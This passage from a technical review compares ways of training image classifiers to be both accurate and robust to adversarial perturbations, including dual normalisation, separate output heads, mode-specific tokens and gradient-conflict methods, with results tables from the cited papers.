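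Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in Xie and Yuille's plot of running statistics. Each layer's scale and offset change what the next layer receives, so two modes with different scales will record different statistics even for identical images. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics for clean and adversarial images with the same scales and offsets, the difference nearly vanished. In a network trained only on clean images, adversarial perturbations of 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size, but the noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6% and the attack lowered it to zero. The properties that make an image adversarial therefore hardly affect a channel's mean and standard deviation beyond what random noise does.

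The same dependence matters when editing a trained network. Combining the adversarial mode's scales and offsets with the clean mode's stored statistics cut accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 from 51.33% to 17.1%. Recomputing the statistics by passing clean images through the adversarial mode brought accuracy back to 51.75%. With the clean mode's scales and offsets, robust accuracy stayed below 1% whichever statistics were used.

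### Two tasks and two linear heads

Zhang and colleagues proposed that co-training involves two tasks rather than two domains. The same weights must provide both clean accuracy and robustness, and these goals conflict. On this view, making some parameters mode-specific should help wherever they are in the network, including in the output layer.

Their test of this, Dual Linear, is the closest published experiment to the plain two-headed network. It is a ResNet-18 with one set of batch normalisation layers and two linear layers on top of the final features, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with the co-training loss, generating the adversarial images with ten PGD steps of 2/255. They ran it only at a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size for CIFAR-10.

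| Network, trained and attacked at 16/255 | Head or mode | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output, one normalisation | Single | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| Dual Linear | Adversarial | 60.72% | 28.84% | 16.50% |
| | Clean | 91.43% | 2.21% | 1.30% |
| Dual batch normalisation | Adversarial | 61.84% | 31.67% | 22.51% |
| | Clean | 94.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One output, with a consistency penalty | Single | 68.86% | 33.61% | 23.60% |

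(For the adversarial mode of dual batch normalisation, the paper also prints an AutoAttack figure of 23.14%.)

Adding only a second linear layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 16.50%, nearly three-quarters of the gain from dual batch normalisation. This is good evidence for the two-task view. However, the adversarial head scored 6 points lower under AutoAttack than the corresponding mode of the dual-normalisation network, and the clean head scored almost 3 points lower on clean images than its corresponding mode. The clean head was also less accurate on clean images than the network with a single output. Some of the conflict between the tasks is probably in earlier layers, where separate output layers cannot relieve it. The single set of mixed statistics may also have lowered accuracy, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

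The heads differ by 15 points under AutoAttack and by 27 under PGD-10, so they must weight the backbone's features differently. But two heads can use exactly the same features and differ by even more, as in the earlier worked example. Zhang and colleagues reported only accuracy, but Dual Linear would be easy to study further because each head is a set of weights on the same features. One could compare the two sets of weights, or remove a direction that one head uses and measure the effect on the other.

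An improvement from a second head is also weak evidence that the network has sorted its features by robustness. In *SOLAR*, sub-networks of different widths each have their own linear head, and every head handles both clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the separate heads raised the sub-networks' clean accuracy by up to 4.71 points and their accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack by up to 7.71. Separate heads can evidently help by reducing competition between sub-networks, even when no head is reserved for clean or adversarial images.

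Robustness also does not require a second head. The network in the last row of the table, which has one output and a consistency penalty like the one in TRADES, beat the adversarial mode of dual batch normalisation on all three measures. It lacks a mode with over 90% clean accuracy, which is what a second head or mode adds.

Full sharing fails worse in some architectures than in others. In the same series of experiments at 16/255, a co-trained ResNet-18 with group normalisation and no mode-specific parameters had 14.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Giving each mode its own scales and offsets raised this only to 18.30%. The same change raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 1.84% to 12.44%.

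### A switch of 768 numbers

Rebuffi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of mode-specific parameters that would work, and found it in a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token using information from all the others. The network also adds a classification token, which starts as the same learned list of numbers for every image. The final classifier usually takes this token as input, but here it takes the average of the patch tokens, so the classification token can affect the prediction only by changing how the network processes the patches.

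Their network had two classification tokens, one for each mode, and shared everything else. They compared this with separate copies of other small parts, on ImageNet at 4/255, with a 40-step PGD attack:

| Separate parameters | Extra parameters | Clean mode: clean / robust | Adversarial mode: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard training | 0 | 82.64% / 0% | – |
| None, adversarial training | 0 | – | 76.88% / 56.19% |
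| None, co-training | 0 | 82.37% / 0% (single mode) | – |
| First layer (patch embedding) | 591,000 | 83.51% / 0.01% | 77.68% / 50.69% |
| Normalisation scales and offsets | 38,000 | 83.63% / 0% | 77.65% / 50.02% |
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56% / 0.01% | 77.69% / 49.87% |

The token makes up less than 0.001% of the network's 86 million parameters. It works about as well as a separate first layer, which has 770 times as many parameters as the token.

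Sharing the backbone reduces robustness, leaving the adversarial mode about six points less robust than a network with adversarial training alone. Reducing the weight on the clean loss from 0.5 to 0.4 narrowed the gap, giving 83.76% clean accuracy in the clean mode and 52.19% robust accuracy in the adversarial mode. Against a stronger mixture of attacks that included AutoAttack, the adversarial mode had 49.55% robust accuracy, compared with 54.15% for adversarial training alone. The 54.15% was a record for ImageNet in 2022, but Bunzel's 2026 comparison includes a model with 62.12%.

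Lowering the weight on the clean loss from 1 to 0.4 improved both modes. The clean mode became more accurate on clean images, which matches AdvProp's finding that a clean mode benefits from being paired with an adversarial mode.

Since the modes differ only in one token, it is possible to blend them:

$$\text{token} = t\cdot \text{token}_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\cdot \text{token}_{\text{adv}}$$

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, clean accuracy rises steadily from 78.25% to 83.76% (81.49% at *t* = 0.5), while robust accuracy declines. The user can choose any value in this range without extra computation. Values slightly outside the range also work, and at *t* = 1.05 clean accuracy was 83.81%.

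Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging all the weights of a standard network and an independently, adversarially trained one sharply reduced accuracy. With 10% of the average coming from the standard network, robust accuracy fell from the adversarially trained network's 56.19% to 8.56%, and clean accuracy fell from 76.88% to 28.72%. With equal proportions, clean accuracy was 0.14%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

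Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points can mix unrelated features, because the networks can hold the same feature in different units. Two standard networks could fail to blend for this reason, so the failure does not show that standard and robust features cannot be blended. The comparison is also uneven, since one blend changes 768 numbers and the other changes 86 million. The successful blend is more informative because it shows that the two modes use the shared layers similarly enough for a smooth path to connect them.

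Rebuffi and colleagues also looked at the filters in the shared first layer. With a weight of 0.2 on the clean loss, the filters resembled those of an adversarially trained network, and with 0.8 they resembled those of a standard network. At 0.4 and 0.6, they contained circle and star patterns that appeared in neither. If co-training stored a standard network and a robust network side by side, the filters would probably be a mixture of the two familiar sets. The new patterns are only a hint of features that serve both modes, because the comparison was made by eye on 28 summary images from a single layer.

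### What so small a switch can control

Changing a token of just 768 numbers can completely change a network's behaviour, even if the network has no separate pathways for the token to choose between. In the worked example, two modes could share the rule sign($x_1 + wm$), where *m* is the average of the weak features, and differ only in *w*. Changing *w* from 10 to 1 turns a fragile rule into a fairly robust one, although both modes use both features. Changing it to 0 makes the rule ignore *m*. The switch is the same size in both cases, so its size doesn't show whether a mode has dropped a feature or only reduced its weight.

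Normalisation scales could create separate pathways if the clean mode set the scales of half the channels to zero and the adversarial mode did the same for the other half. A builder can check a trained network for this by listing the channels that each mode suppresses. A token cannot switch off a channel so directly, and Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why the token has such a large effect.

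The two tokens are almost perpendicular, with a measured cosine of 0.14. This is weak evidence about the features that the shared layers compute, because the tokens are inputs to those layers and random lists of 768 numbers are nearly perpendicular too.

One test used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted the shape as the correct answer. A standard network scored 30.47%, while the co-trained network scored 56.48% in its adversarial mode and 39.77% in its clean mode. The clean mode therefore relies more on shape than a standard network does. Shape is a cue usually associated with robust networks, yet clean modes of this kind have almost no robust accuracy. This suggests that the clean mode combines robust and non-robust features, and that the non-robust ones are enough to make it fail under attack.

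The other result comes from adapting the co-trained network to CIFAR-10. Starting from the adversarial token and retraining only the final classifier gave 90.28% accuracy. Retraining the token as well gave 97.73%, almost the same as starting from the clean token. The shared weights had not changed, so they could already support the higher accuracy with a suitable token. An adversarial mode can evidently leave useful capacities of the backbone unused. This gives some support to the idea of selection, but it doesn't show whether the unused capacities are non-robust features.

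### One network for a range of budgets

Mode-specific parameters can also vary continuously. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* gives the network the weight on the adversarial loss as an input. Small added networks convert this weight into a scale and an offset for every channel, and training covers many values of this weight. This alone did not match the accuracy of networks trained for one setting, so the method also uses dual batch normalisation, with one set for a weight of zero and the other for all other values.

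The split between zero and nonzero weights was based on separate ResNet-34 networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a fixed weight on the adversarial loss. The final-layer statistics of the network with no adversarial loss differed clearly from those of the others, even the one with a weight of 0.1, while the statistics for all the nonzero weights largely overlapped. This is possibly because even a little adversarial training makes a network give up many non-robust features. But the networks also differed in their scales and offsets, and Zhang and colleagues later showed that these differences can shift the statistics by themselves.

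Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, use the perturbation budget as the input. Their Threat Conditional Network first turns the budget ε into a list of sines and cosines. A small network converts this list into two numbers per channel, Γ and *B*, which adjust the channel's features *F*(*x*):

$$\big(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon)\big)\,F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

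During training, each image comes with a budget of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 out of 255, with extra weight on 0. The additions increase the size of a ResNet-18 by 4.6% and its computation by less than 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu compared this one network, set to the budget of each attack, with five specialists, each trained for a single budget:

| Attack and network | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
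|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, matching specialist | 95.09% | 86.80% | 79.28% | 65.51% | 43.10% |
| PGD-20, one network | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| AutoAttack, matching specialist | 95.09% | 83.65% | 75.03% | 56.07% | 31.29% |
| AutoAttack, one network | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |

Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best specialist at every budget under all the attacks they used, but in their own AutoAttack results it falls behind at budgets of 2/255 and above, and trails by 6 points at 8/255. With a larger backbone, WideResNet-28-10, it trails by 13 points at 8/255 (24.47% against 37.51%). The user also has to tell the network which budget to expect, although in practice the attacker chooses it.

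The clean setting of this network is less fragile than the clean modes described above. Under a PGD-20 attack at 1/255, the network set to a budget of 0 kept 86.60% accuracy, compared with 57.86% for a standard network. At 8/255, the figures were 11.68% and 0%. A single smooth function produces the parameters for all budgets, which probably keeps the clean setting similar to the more robust settings near it. This robustness is useful in a switchable classifier, although clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower. It is a drawback for a researcher who wants a clean mode that isolates non-robust features.

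Hou and Liu also measured where in the network the settings diverge. They passed clean images through the network at settings 0 and 8/255 and recorded the distance between the two sets of features at six successive points, then did the same for two specialists trained at those budgets. The distance between the settings was 27% of the distance between the specialists at the first point, and the proportion rose at every later point to reach 87% at the class scores. The early proportions are low partly because separately trained networks arrange their features differently, which inflates the distance between specialists everywhere except at the output. Even so, the two settings began with similar features and ended with class scores almost as far apart as the specialists'.

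## Heads that branch off early in the network

Two linear heads can only weight the same final features differently. Heads that branch off earlier have layers of their own, so each can compute features that the other lacks. The extra layers make the network larger by an amount that depends on where the heads branch off.

WideResNet-34-10, a common network in robustness research, illustrates the costs. It has one convolutional layer, then three blocks of ten convolutional layers each, then a linear layer that gives the class scores. Each block has twice as many channels as the one before, which quadruples the weights per layer, but it works on a quarter as many image positions. The three blocks therefore need about the same computation, while the last one holds about three-quarters of the weights. If a second head copies everything after the branching point, it adds roughly the following:

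| Branching point | Extra weights | Extra computation to run both heads |
|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 95% | 67% |
| After block 2 | 76% | 34% |
| After block 3 (two linear heads) | 0.01% | Almost none |

A network that branches after block 1 is nearly as large as two separate networks, although its heads share a third of the layers.

Private layers can use only what the shared layers pass on. If the shared layers in the earlier example passed on only the sum $x_1 + 10m$, an adversarial head could not recover the robust feature $x_1$, however many layers it had. If they passed on only $x_1$, a clean head could not use *m*. How the shared layers are trained therefore matters as much as the size of the heads.

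Private layers also don't force the heads to use different features, because each head may learn its own copy of the same robust feature.

### Dual Head Adversarial Training

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Head Adversarial Training*, built a network that branches after block 1. They had noticed that networks trained with TRADES were robust in different ways depending on the penalty β and the length of training. For example, an attack made against a network after 76 epochs (passes through the training data) did not cause the same error after 91. They wanted to combine these kinds of robustness in one model.

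Training a WideResNet-34-10 of this kind takes four steps:

1. Train a complete network adversarially. Everything after block 1 becomes the main head.
2. Freeze the first convolutional layer and block 1, which both heads will share.
3. Attach a second head with the same structure as the main head, and train it adversarially with a different setting, such as a smaller β.
4. Freeze both heads and train a small network to merge their class scores.

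The merging network first uses eight learned filters to combine the two heads' scores for each class. It then applies 16 more filters to each of the 45 pairs of classes. This lets it learn, for example, that attacks often turn one particular class into another. A final linear layer produces the merged scores. The merging network trains for 15 epochs with a TRADES loss and a β of 2.

The full procedure took about 2.2 times as long as TRADES alone. A faster version copies the main head and trains the copy for 15 more epochs, which brings the total to about 1.4 times as long as TRADES alone.

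These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second:

| Training of the two heads | Main head | Second head | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 and β = 3 | 84.97% / 53.08% | 86.45% / 50.31% | 86.78% / 55.38% |
| TRADES, β = 3 and β = 2 | 86.97% / 50.80% | 87.73% / 49.64% | 87.97% / 53.41% |
| TRADES, 76 and 91 epochs | 84.97% / 53.08% | 85.87% / 52.53% | 85.93% / 54.27% |
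| Standard adversarial training, 160 and 175 epochs | 87.32% / 44.23% | 87.98% / 43.96% | 87.84% / 45.06% |

In the first row, the main head is the same as a network trained with TRADES alone. Merging the two heads improved on its accuracy by 1.8 points on clean images and 2.3 points under AutoAttack. The second head alone achieved most of the clean gain, but the merged output was more robust than either head.

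This gain does not show that the heads divided robust from non-robust features, because both had adversarial training. In the third row, the heads used the same loss and β and differed only in 15 epochs of training, yet merging added 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Combining classifiers that make different mistakes often improves accuracy, even if they rely on the same kind of feature. The extra weights may also have helped, which the results can't rule out because they include no single network of the same size. Some of the gain could also come from the merged output being harder to attack. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy 1.5 points below the result of a targeted gradient attack, compared with 0.02 points for TRADES alone.

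### A clean head beside an adversarial head

A second experiment is more relevant to separating features, because it paired a head trained on clean images with one trained on adversarial images. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on clean CIFAR-100 images for 40 epochs and used it as the main head. They then attached a slightly modified ResNet-18 as a second head after the first group of residual blocks, and trained it and the merging network on PGD-10 attacks. The second head had about half as many weights as the main one.

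They also tried a compromise in which the main head trained against a weak attack, with two PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. All the test attacks had a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training alone | 78.56% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Clean main head, TRADES second head | 73.86% | 14.89% | 10.65% |
| Clean main head, standard adversarial second head | 74.64% | 13.27% | 9.71% |
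| Weak-attack TRADES main head, TRADES second head | 68.72% | 22.23% | 20.30% |
| TRADES main head, TRADES second head | 59.57% | 28.91% | 26.36% |
| TRADES alone | 58.13% | 27.59% | 26.18% |

With a clean main head and a TRADES second head, the merged output was 15.7 points more accurate than TRADES alone on clean images (73.86%), but 15.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack (10.65%). For comparison, a system that picked at random between the two separate networks, using the clean one for 77% of images, would have the same expected clean accuracy. Its expected accuracy under attack would be at least 6.0%, because the TRADES network alone resists attacks on 26.18% of images. The merged network exceeds this minimum, so the design did achieve something, although the random choice might exceed it too.

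With two TRADES heads, merging added 1.3 points under PGD-20 but only 0.2 under AutoAttack, so the benefit seen on CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100.

For these CIFAR-100 networks, Jiang and colleagues reported only merged scores, so we can't tell how robust the adversarial head is by itself. It might be much more robust than the merged output, because the merging network gives weight to the clean head's wrong answers, or it might have little robustness of its own. Merging can also increase robustness. On CIFAR-10, it made the output more robust than either head. The merged score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the adversarial head's robustness.

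In an experiment by Hou and Liu, by contrast, an ensemble of five complete networks, apparently one specialist for each budget, had 20.13% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, while the specialist for that budget scored 43.10% alone. The networks shared no weights, but the robust member's contribution was evidently still lost when they were combined.

Measuring the adversarial head's own robustness would require attacking that head directly, ignoring the clean head and the merging network. A useful comparison would be the same ResNet-18 with adversarial training in every layer. Any gap would show how much robustness the adversarial head loses by using features from frozen layers trained only on clean images.

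### The cost of sharing the first layers

That loss could be large. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided image classifiers into six modules and trained each network on either clean or adversarial images. They then froze the modules on one side of a cut-off point, reset the rest, and retrained those with the other kind of image.

On CIFAR-10, a network became robust only if its early layers had adversarial training, and adversarially retraining just the late layers of a network trained on clean images failed. In a layer-by-layer test on ResNet-18, the benefit of adversarial retraining levelled off after the first seven layers, and the first layer contributed most. On ImageNet, middle layers also mattered, but robustness was still poor when the first two modules were left out of adversarial training. Those two modules correspond roughly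 to the part that Jiang and colleagues trained on clean images and froze, so their adversarial head probably started at a disadvantage.

When Siddiqui and Breuel retrained only the late layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images, the network kept much of its robustness. So a head trained on clean images and attached to frozen, adversarially trained layers would probably inherit some robustness, which is a drawback if the head is meant to isolate non-robust features.

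The first layers also seem important for robustness in CLIP, a different kind of network that classifies images by matching them with text. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started at the input and replaced parts of standard CLIP one after another with the corresponding parts of FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned version. Replacing only the first layer, which converts image patches into tokens, raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0% on a set of object photographs. Also replacing the attention part of the first transformer block raised it to 80.7%, and later replacements added little.

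Nie and colleagues found two changes that may explain this. FARE's first layer passes on less fine detail, which is where much of an adversarial perturbation lies. The output of its first attention step also varies less between images. The average cosine similarity between that step's output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in standard CLIP. FARE seems to extract edges and textures later, because its third to sixth blocks resemble the first block of standard CLIP more than its own first block does.

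Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network provides further, weaker evidence. As its budget setting rises from 0 to 8/255, the reported scale on the features falls by an average of 0.032 in the first four layers and 0.008 in the last four. The average adjustments are therefore largest near the input, although individual channels may change more than these layer values show.

Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) reached a partly different conclusion in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then reset selected blocks and retrained them adversarially. Retraining only the first block reduced both clean and robust accuracy, while making later blocks trainable caused a milder decline. Early layers may be important for robustness, but retraining them alone may still work poorly because the frozen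 later layers were trained on the original features. It is therefore uncertain how much a frozen clean block hurts performance, and the effect may depend on how much of the network is trainable.

If clean and robust networks differ mainly in their first layers, even a branch after block 1 may come too late, and the private layers could go at the front instead. Nie and colleagues' method, R-Adapt, freezes all of CLIP's weights, blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed adjustment to the first transformer block. Averaged over 16 classification datasets, it was 10.8 points more accurate than FARE on clean images and 4.4 points more accurate under attack. Switching these changes off restores the original model. A two-mode network could use the same arrangement, but computing both predictions would take two passes through the shared layers, as with mode-specific normalisation or tokens.

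### Second heads with other purposes

Some networks with similar names use their second head for something other than classification. *THAT* (Two Head Adversarial Training; Wu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) puts both heads at the end of a shared ResNet. One head classifies adversarial images, and the other turns each of them into a feature vector, a list of 128 numbers. A second, frozen network produces feature vectors for the clean originals. Training moves each adversarial image's vector closer to that of its original and further from those of other images.

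On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 16/255 and a random wrong class as each attack's target, this raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.81% to 53.29% and its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack from 37.74% to 39.59%. These improvements provide little evidence about separating robust from non-robust features, because neither head trains on clean images and the second head encourages the backbone to represent clean and attacked images alike.

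In *Auxiliary Training*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues added several auxiliary classifiers after the shared convolutional layers. The primary classifier trains on clean images, while the auxiliary classifiers train on images with noise, blur, rotation, or altered contrast and brightness. Late in training, a penalty pulls the classifiers' weights together until they match, after which only the primary classifier remains. Without this merging, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.47% to 78.32%, so the primary classifier benefited from becoming more like the others.

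This method uses non-adversarial corruptions, but one variant trained the primary classifier on PGD attacks and the auxiliary classifiers still on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, this variant reached 85.76% clean accuracy and 46.45% accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack, compared with 83.90% and 43.52% for adversarial training alone. Extra heads can evidently improve a shared backbone during training even if the final model does not keep them.

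A "branch" may also have no layers of its own. The dual-branch method in *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) sends clean and adversarial images through the same network. Both kinds of image use the same class prototypes (reference points for each class), but only the clean images update them.

### Networks with several exits

Multi-exit networks attach classifiers, called exits, at several depths and save computation by classifying easy images at the early exits. Each exit shares all the layers before it with the later exits. Comparing exits can therefore show how attacks transfer between heads that share different amounts of the backbone, though these networks do not assign clean and adversarial images to different heads.

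Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, added six early exits to a ResNet-38, two in each group of residual blocks. The exits increased computation by less than 2%, and they trained every exit on both clean and adversarial images. Each image left the network at the first exit whose prediction was confident enough.

The network's robustness depended heavily on which attacks were used in training. When Hu and colleagues generated training attacks only against the final exit, the network had 42.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks on that exit, but only 5.58% under attacks on the second exit. They then attacked each exit in turn and trained on whichever resulting image did the most damage across all exits. This raised the worst result to 43.32%, with 83.79% clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-38 with adversarial training had 42.29% robust accuracy and 83.62% clean accuracy, and the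 multi-exit network used 27% less computation. An adversarial head trained on attacks against another head may therefore be vulnerable to attacks aimed at it, as the second exit was.

*NEO-KD* (2023) measured more directly how attacks transfer between exits, using a CIFAR-100 network with seven exits. It took clean images that every exit classified correctly, attacked one exit at a time and counted the errors at the others. With ordinary adversarial training, attacks fooled their target exit 77% of the time on average and the other exits 24% of the time. Attacks transferred more often between neighbouring exits. Those on exit 6 fooled exit 7 in 42% of cases, compared with 13% for those on exit 1.

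This pattern suggests that heads with more private layers between them can differ more in how they fail. The exits also differ in depth, however, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of private layers. Low transfer does not prove that heads use different features, and neither does a gap in robust accuracy.

*NEO-KD* also introduced a training method to reduce transfer. On attacked images, each exit is trained to match the average of its own and its neighbours' predictions on the clean images. Another loss term trains different exits to assign probability to different sets of wrong classes. Average transfer to other exits fell from 23.7% to 20.1%, but the success rate against the target exits also fell, from 77% to 61%. As a share of that success rate, transfer rose slightly, from 31% to 33%. The exits became harder to attack, but these figures don't show that they became more independent.

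The order of training may matter for any design with several heads. In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) compared training the backbone and exits together, training the exits separately, and training the backbone first and then the whole network. The last approach consistently improved accuracy and efficiency. They did not study adversarial heads, but their result suggests testing Jiang and colleagues' design with an extra step, unfreezing the frozen layers after the second head has learned from them and then training the whole network together. This might give the adversarial head better early features, but it could lower the clean head's accuracy.

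None of the multi-head designs in the following table provides separate robust accuracies for a clean head and an adversarial head that branch off early:

| Design | Shared layers | Training images for each head | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | First layer and block 1 | Adversarial training for both heads, with different settings | Each head and the merged output |
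| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-100, clean main head | First layer and first residual group, frozen after clean training | Main head: clean; second head: adversarial training | Merged output only |
| Wu and colleagues | Entire ResNet backbone | Both heads: adversarial; second head matches features of clean originals | Classifier, on clean and attacked images |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues, main version | All convolutional layers | Primary: clean; auxiliaries: corrupted | Primary classifier only |
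| Hu and colleagues | All layers before the earlier exit | Every exit: clean and adversarial | Whole network, under attacks on single exits and on all exits |
| *NEO-KD* | All layers before the earlier exit | Every exit: clean and adversarial | Each exit under attack, plus transfer between exits |

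## Training losses that push robust and non-robust information apart

In the basic two-headed network, both heads learn to predict each image's true label. This penalises the adversarial head for using fragile features but does not penalise the clean head for using robust ones. Neither loss depends on which features the other head uses, so neither rises if both heads rely on the same robust feature, such as the shape of a cat's ears.

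Some researchers have trained networks to separate robust and non-robust information by giving two parts of the network different labels for the same image, or by penalising overlap between the two parts' features. Others have worked on a more basic problem, that the clean and adversarial losses may push the shared layers' weights in different directions.

### Conflict in the shared layers

The gradient of a loss is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. In a two-headed network, the backbone receives a gradient $g_c$ from the clean loss and a gradient $g_a$ from the adversarial loss. The two conflict when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, because a small step opposite to either gradient lowers its own loss but raises the other.

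In the worked example, the two losses conflict if the backbone has a single unit, which holds $x_1 + wm$, and both heads classify by its sign. Raising *w* from 1 to 10 improves clean accuracy but destroys robust accuracy, so the clean loss pushes *w* up and the adversarial loss pushes it down. With a second unit, the backbone could pass on $x_1$ and *m* separately, and each head could learn its own weights for them. The conflict therefore depends partly on the capacity of the shared layers.

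Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measured conflict in networks with a single output, using the quantity

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1-\cos(g_c, g_a)\big)$$

They found that μ was higher under ordinary co-training than under their own method, and proved that under an ℓ2 attack it can grow no faster than the square of the budget. This limit holds because μ never exceeds half the squared distance between the two gradients, and in a smooth network that distance is at most proportional to the budget. The result is only an upper limit, and μ is a loose measure of conflict. It is above zero whenever the gradients differ in direction, even if a step along either would lower both losses. It also shrinks as the network fits its training data, because both gradients get shorter.

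Their method, CA-AT, sets a target γ for the cosine between the update and the clean gradient. If φ, the cosine between the two gradients, is below the target, CA-AT adds just enough of the clean gradient to reach it:

$$g^* = g_a + \lambda g_c, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\|g_a\|}{\|g_c\|}\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - \varphi\right)$$

With γ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, λ is 1.33 when the gradients are perpendicular and 1.67 when φ is −0.6. If φ already exceeds γ, CA-AT uses only the clean gradient. Every update is therefore within 37 degrees of the clean gradient, which makes the reported robustness surprising. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had an accuracy of 86.59% on clean images and 74.42% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 82.39% and 47.03% for co-training.

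There is good reason to doubt the robust accuracy figures. When Xue and colleagues raised the budget to 32/255, an eighth of each pixel's range, accuracy under PGD fell only to 70.33%. Under a related attack that uses momentum, it was 71.82% at both 24/255 and 32/255, and the co-trained network's score also did not change between those two budgets. The attacks were probably not moving the images as far as the budget allowed. AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 63.01%. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not include the full AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 tests do, and Xue and colleagues describe the improvement there as more limited.

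*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mixes three gradients for each batch of images: a clean gradient, an adversarial gradient, and a second adversarial gradient taken after a small, harmful change to the weights. Training on the last gradient alone is an existing method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). To choose the mix, *ExGrad* tries a small step along each gradient and measures its effect on attacked images by the correct class's score minus the highest other score. It then uses the proportions with the best predicted effect. The coefficients must add up to 1 but can be negative, and a setting *R* limits how far they can move from being equal.

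On CIFAR-10, the best mixture usually subtracted the clean gradient. At *R* = 0.8, the clean coefficient was negative in 58% of batches in the first epoch and soon in nearly all of them. But the resulting update still pointed partly along the clean gradient. Over the last 50 epochs, its component in that direction averaged 73% of the clean gradient's length at *R* = 0.8 and 27% at *R* = 1.0. Even at *R* = 1.2, the update pointed against the clean gradient in only 22% of batches. Because the clean gradient was subtracted, the positive component along it must have come from the adversarial gradients, which evidently overlap with it considerably. Much of what improves robustness in these networks therefore also improves clean accuracy.

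Subtracting the clean term lowered clean accuracy, however. When Ye and colleagues moved its coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2, clean accuracy fell from 84.91% to 81.17%, while accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 55.53% to 57.40%. Gains under PGD did not always carry over to stronger attacks. At *R* = 1.0, the full method beat AWP by 2.5 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 0.4 under AutoAttack. The results on CIFAR-100 were better, with *R* = 0.8 raising clean accuracy from 53.96% to 57.80% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.78% to 27.53%.

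Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tested whether removing the conflict would help for a different pair of losses. They trained a network on clean and attacked images together and added a penalty on the distance between its internal features for the two versions of each image. The penalty's gradient was nearly perpendicular to that of the classification losses, and the two gradients conflicted in over 40% of the parameters.

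Their remedy was a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing gradients. Applied to the clean features, it means that the penalty can pull the attacked image's features towards the clean ones but cannot pull the clean ones towards the attacked ones. They also tried separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images during training. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

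| Change to the training | Cosine between gradients | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| Both | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% |

The stop-gradient alone removed most of the gradient conflict, yet both accuracies fell slightly, so reducing this conflict does not guarantee a better network. The stop-gradient helped only when combined with separate normalisation. Waseda and colleagues suggest that it also weakens the penalty, which lets clean and attacked features become less similar and makes shared normalisation work less well.

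Another option is to put a stop-gradient between the backbone and one head of a two-headed network. If the clean loss cannot update the backbone, it no longer conflicts with the adversarial loss there, but the clean head can use only the features that adversarial training preserves. This would suit someone who wants a robust backbone with a second output, though it would defeat the purpose of a clean head meant to hold non-robust features.

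*Robust Alignment* traces the loss of clean accuracy to particular training images. It calls an image a boundary image if the network classifies it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can change the prediction. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, cutting these images' perturbation to a tenth or to zero made almost no difference to robustness, and a suitably reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images badly damaged robustness. Some of the conflict between the two losses may therefore come from attacked images that contribute little to robustness.

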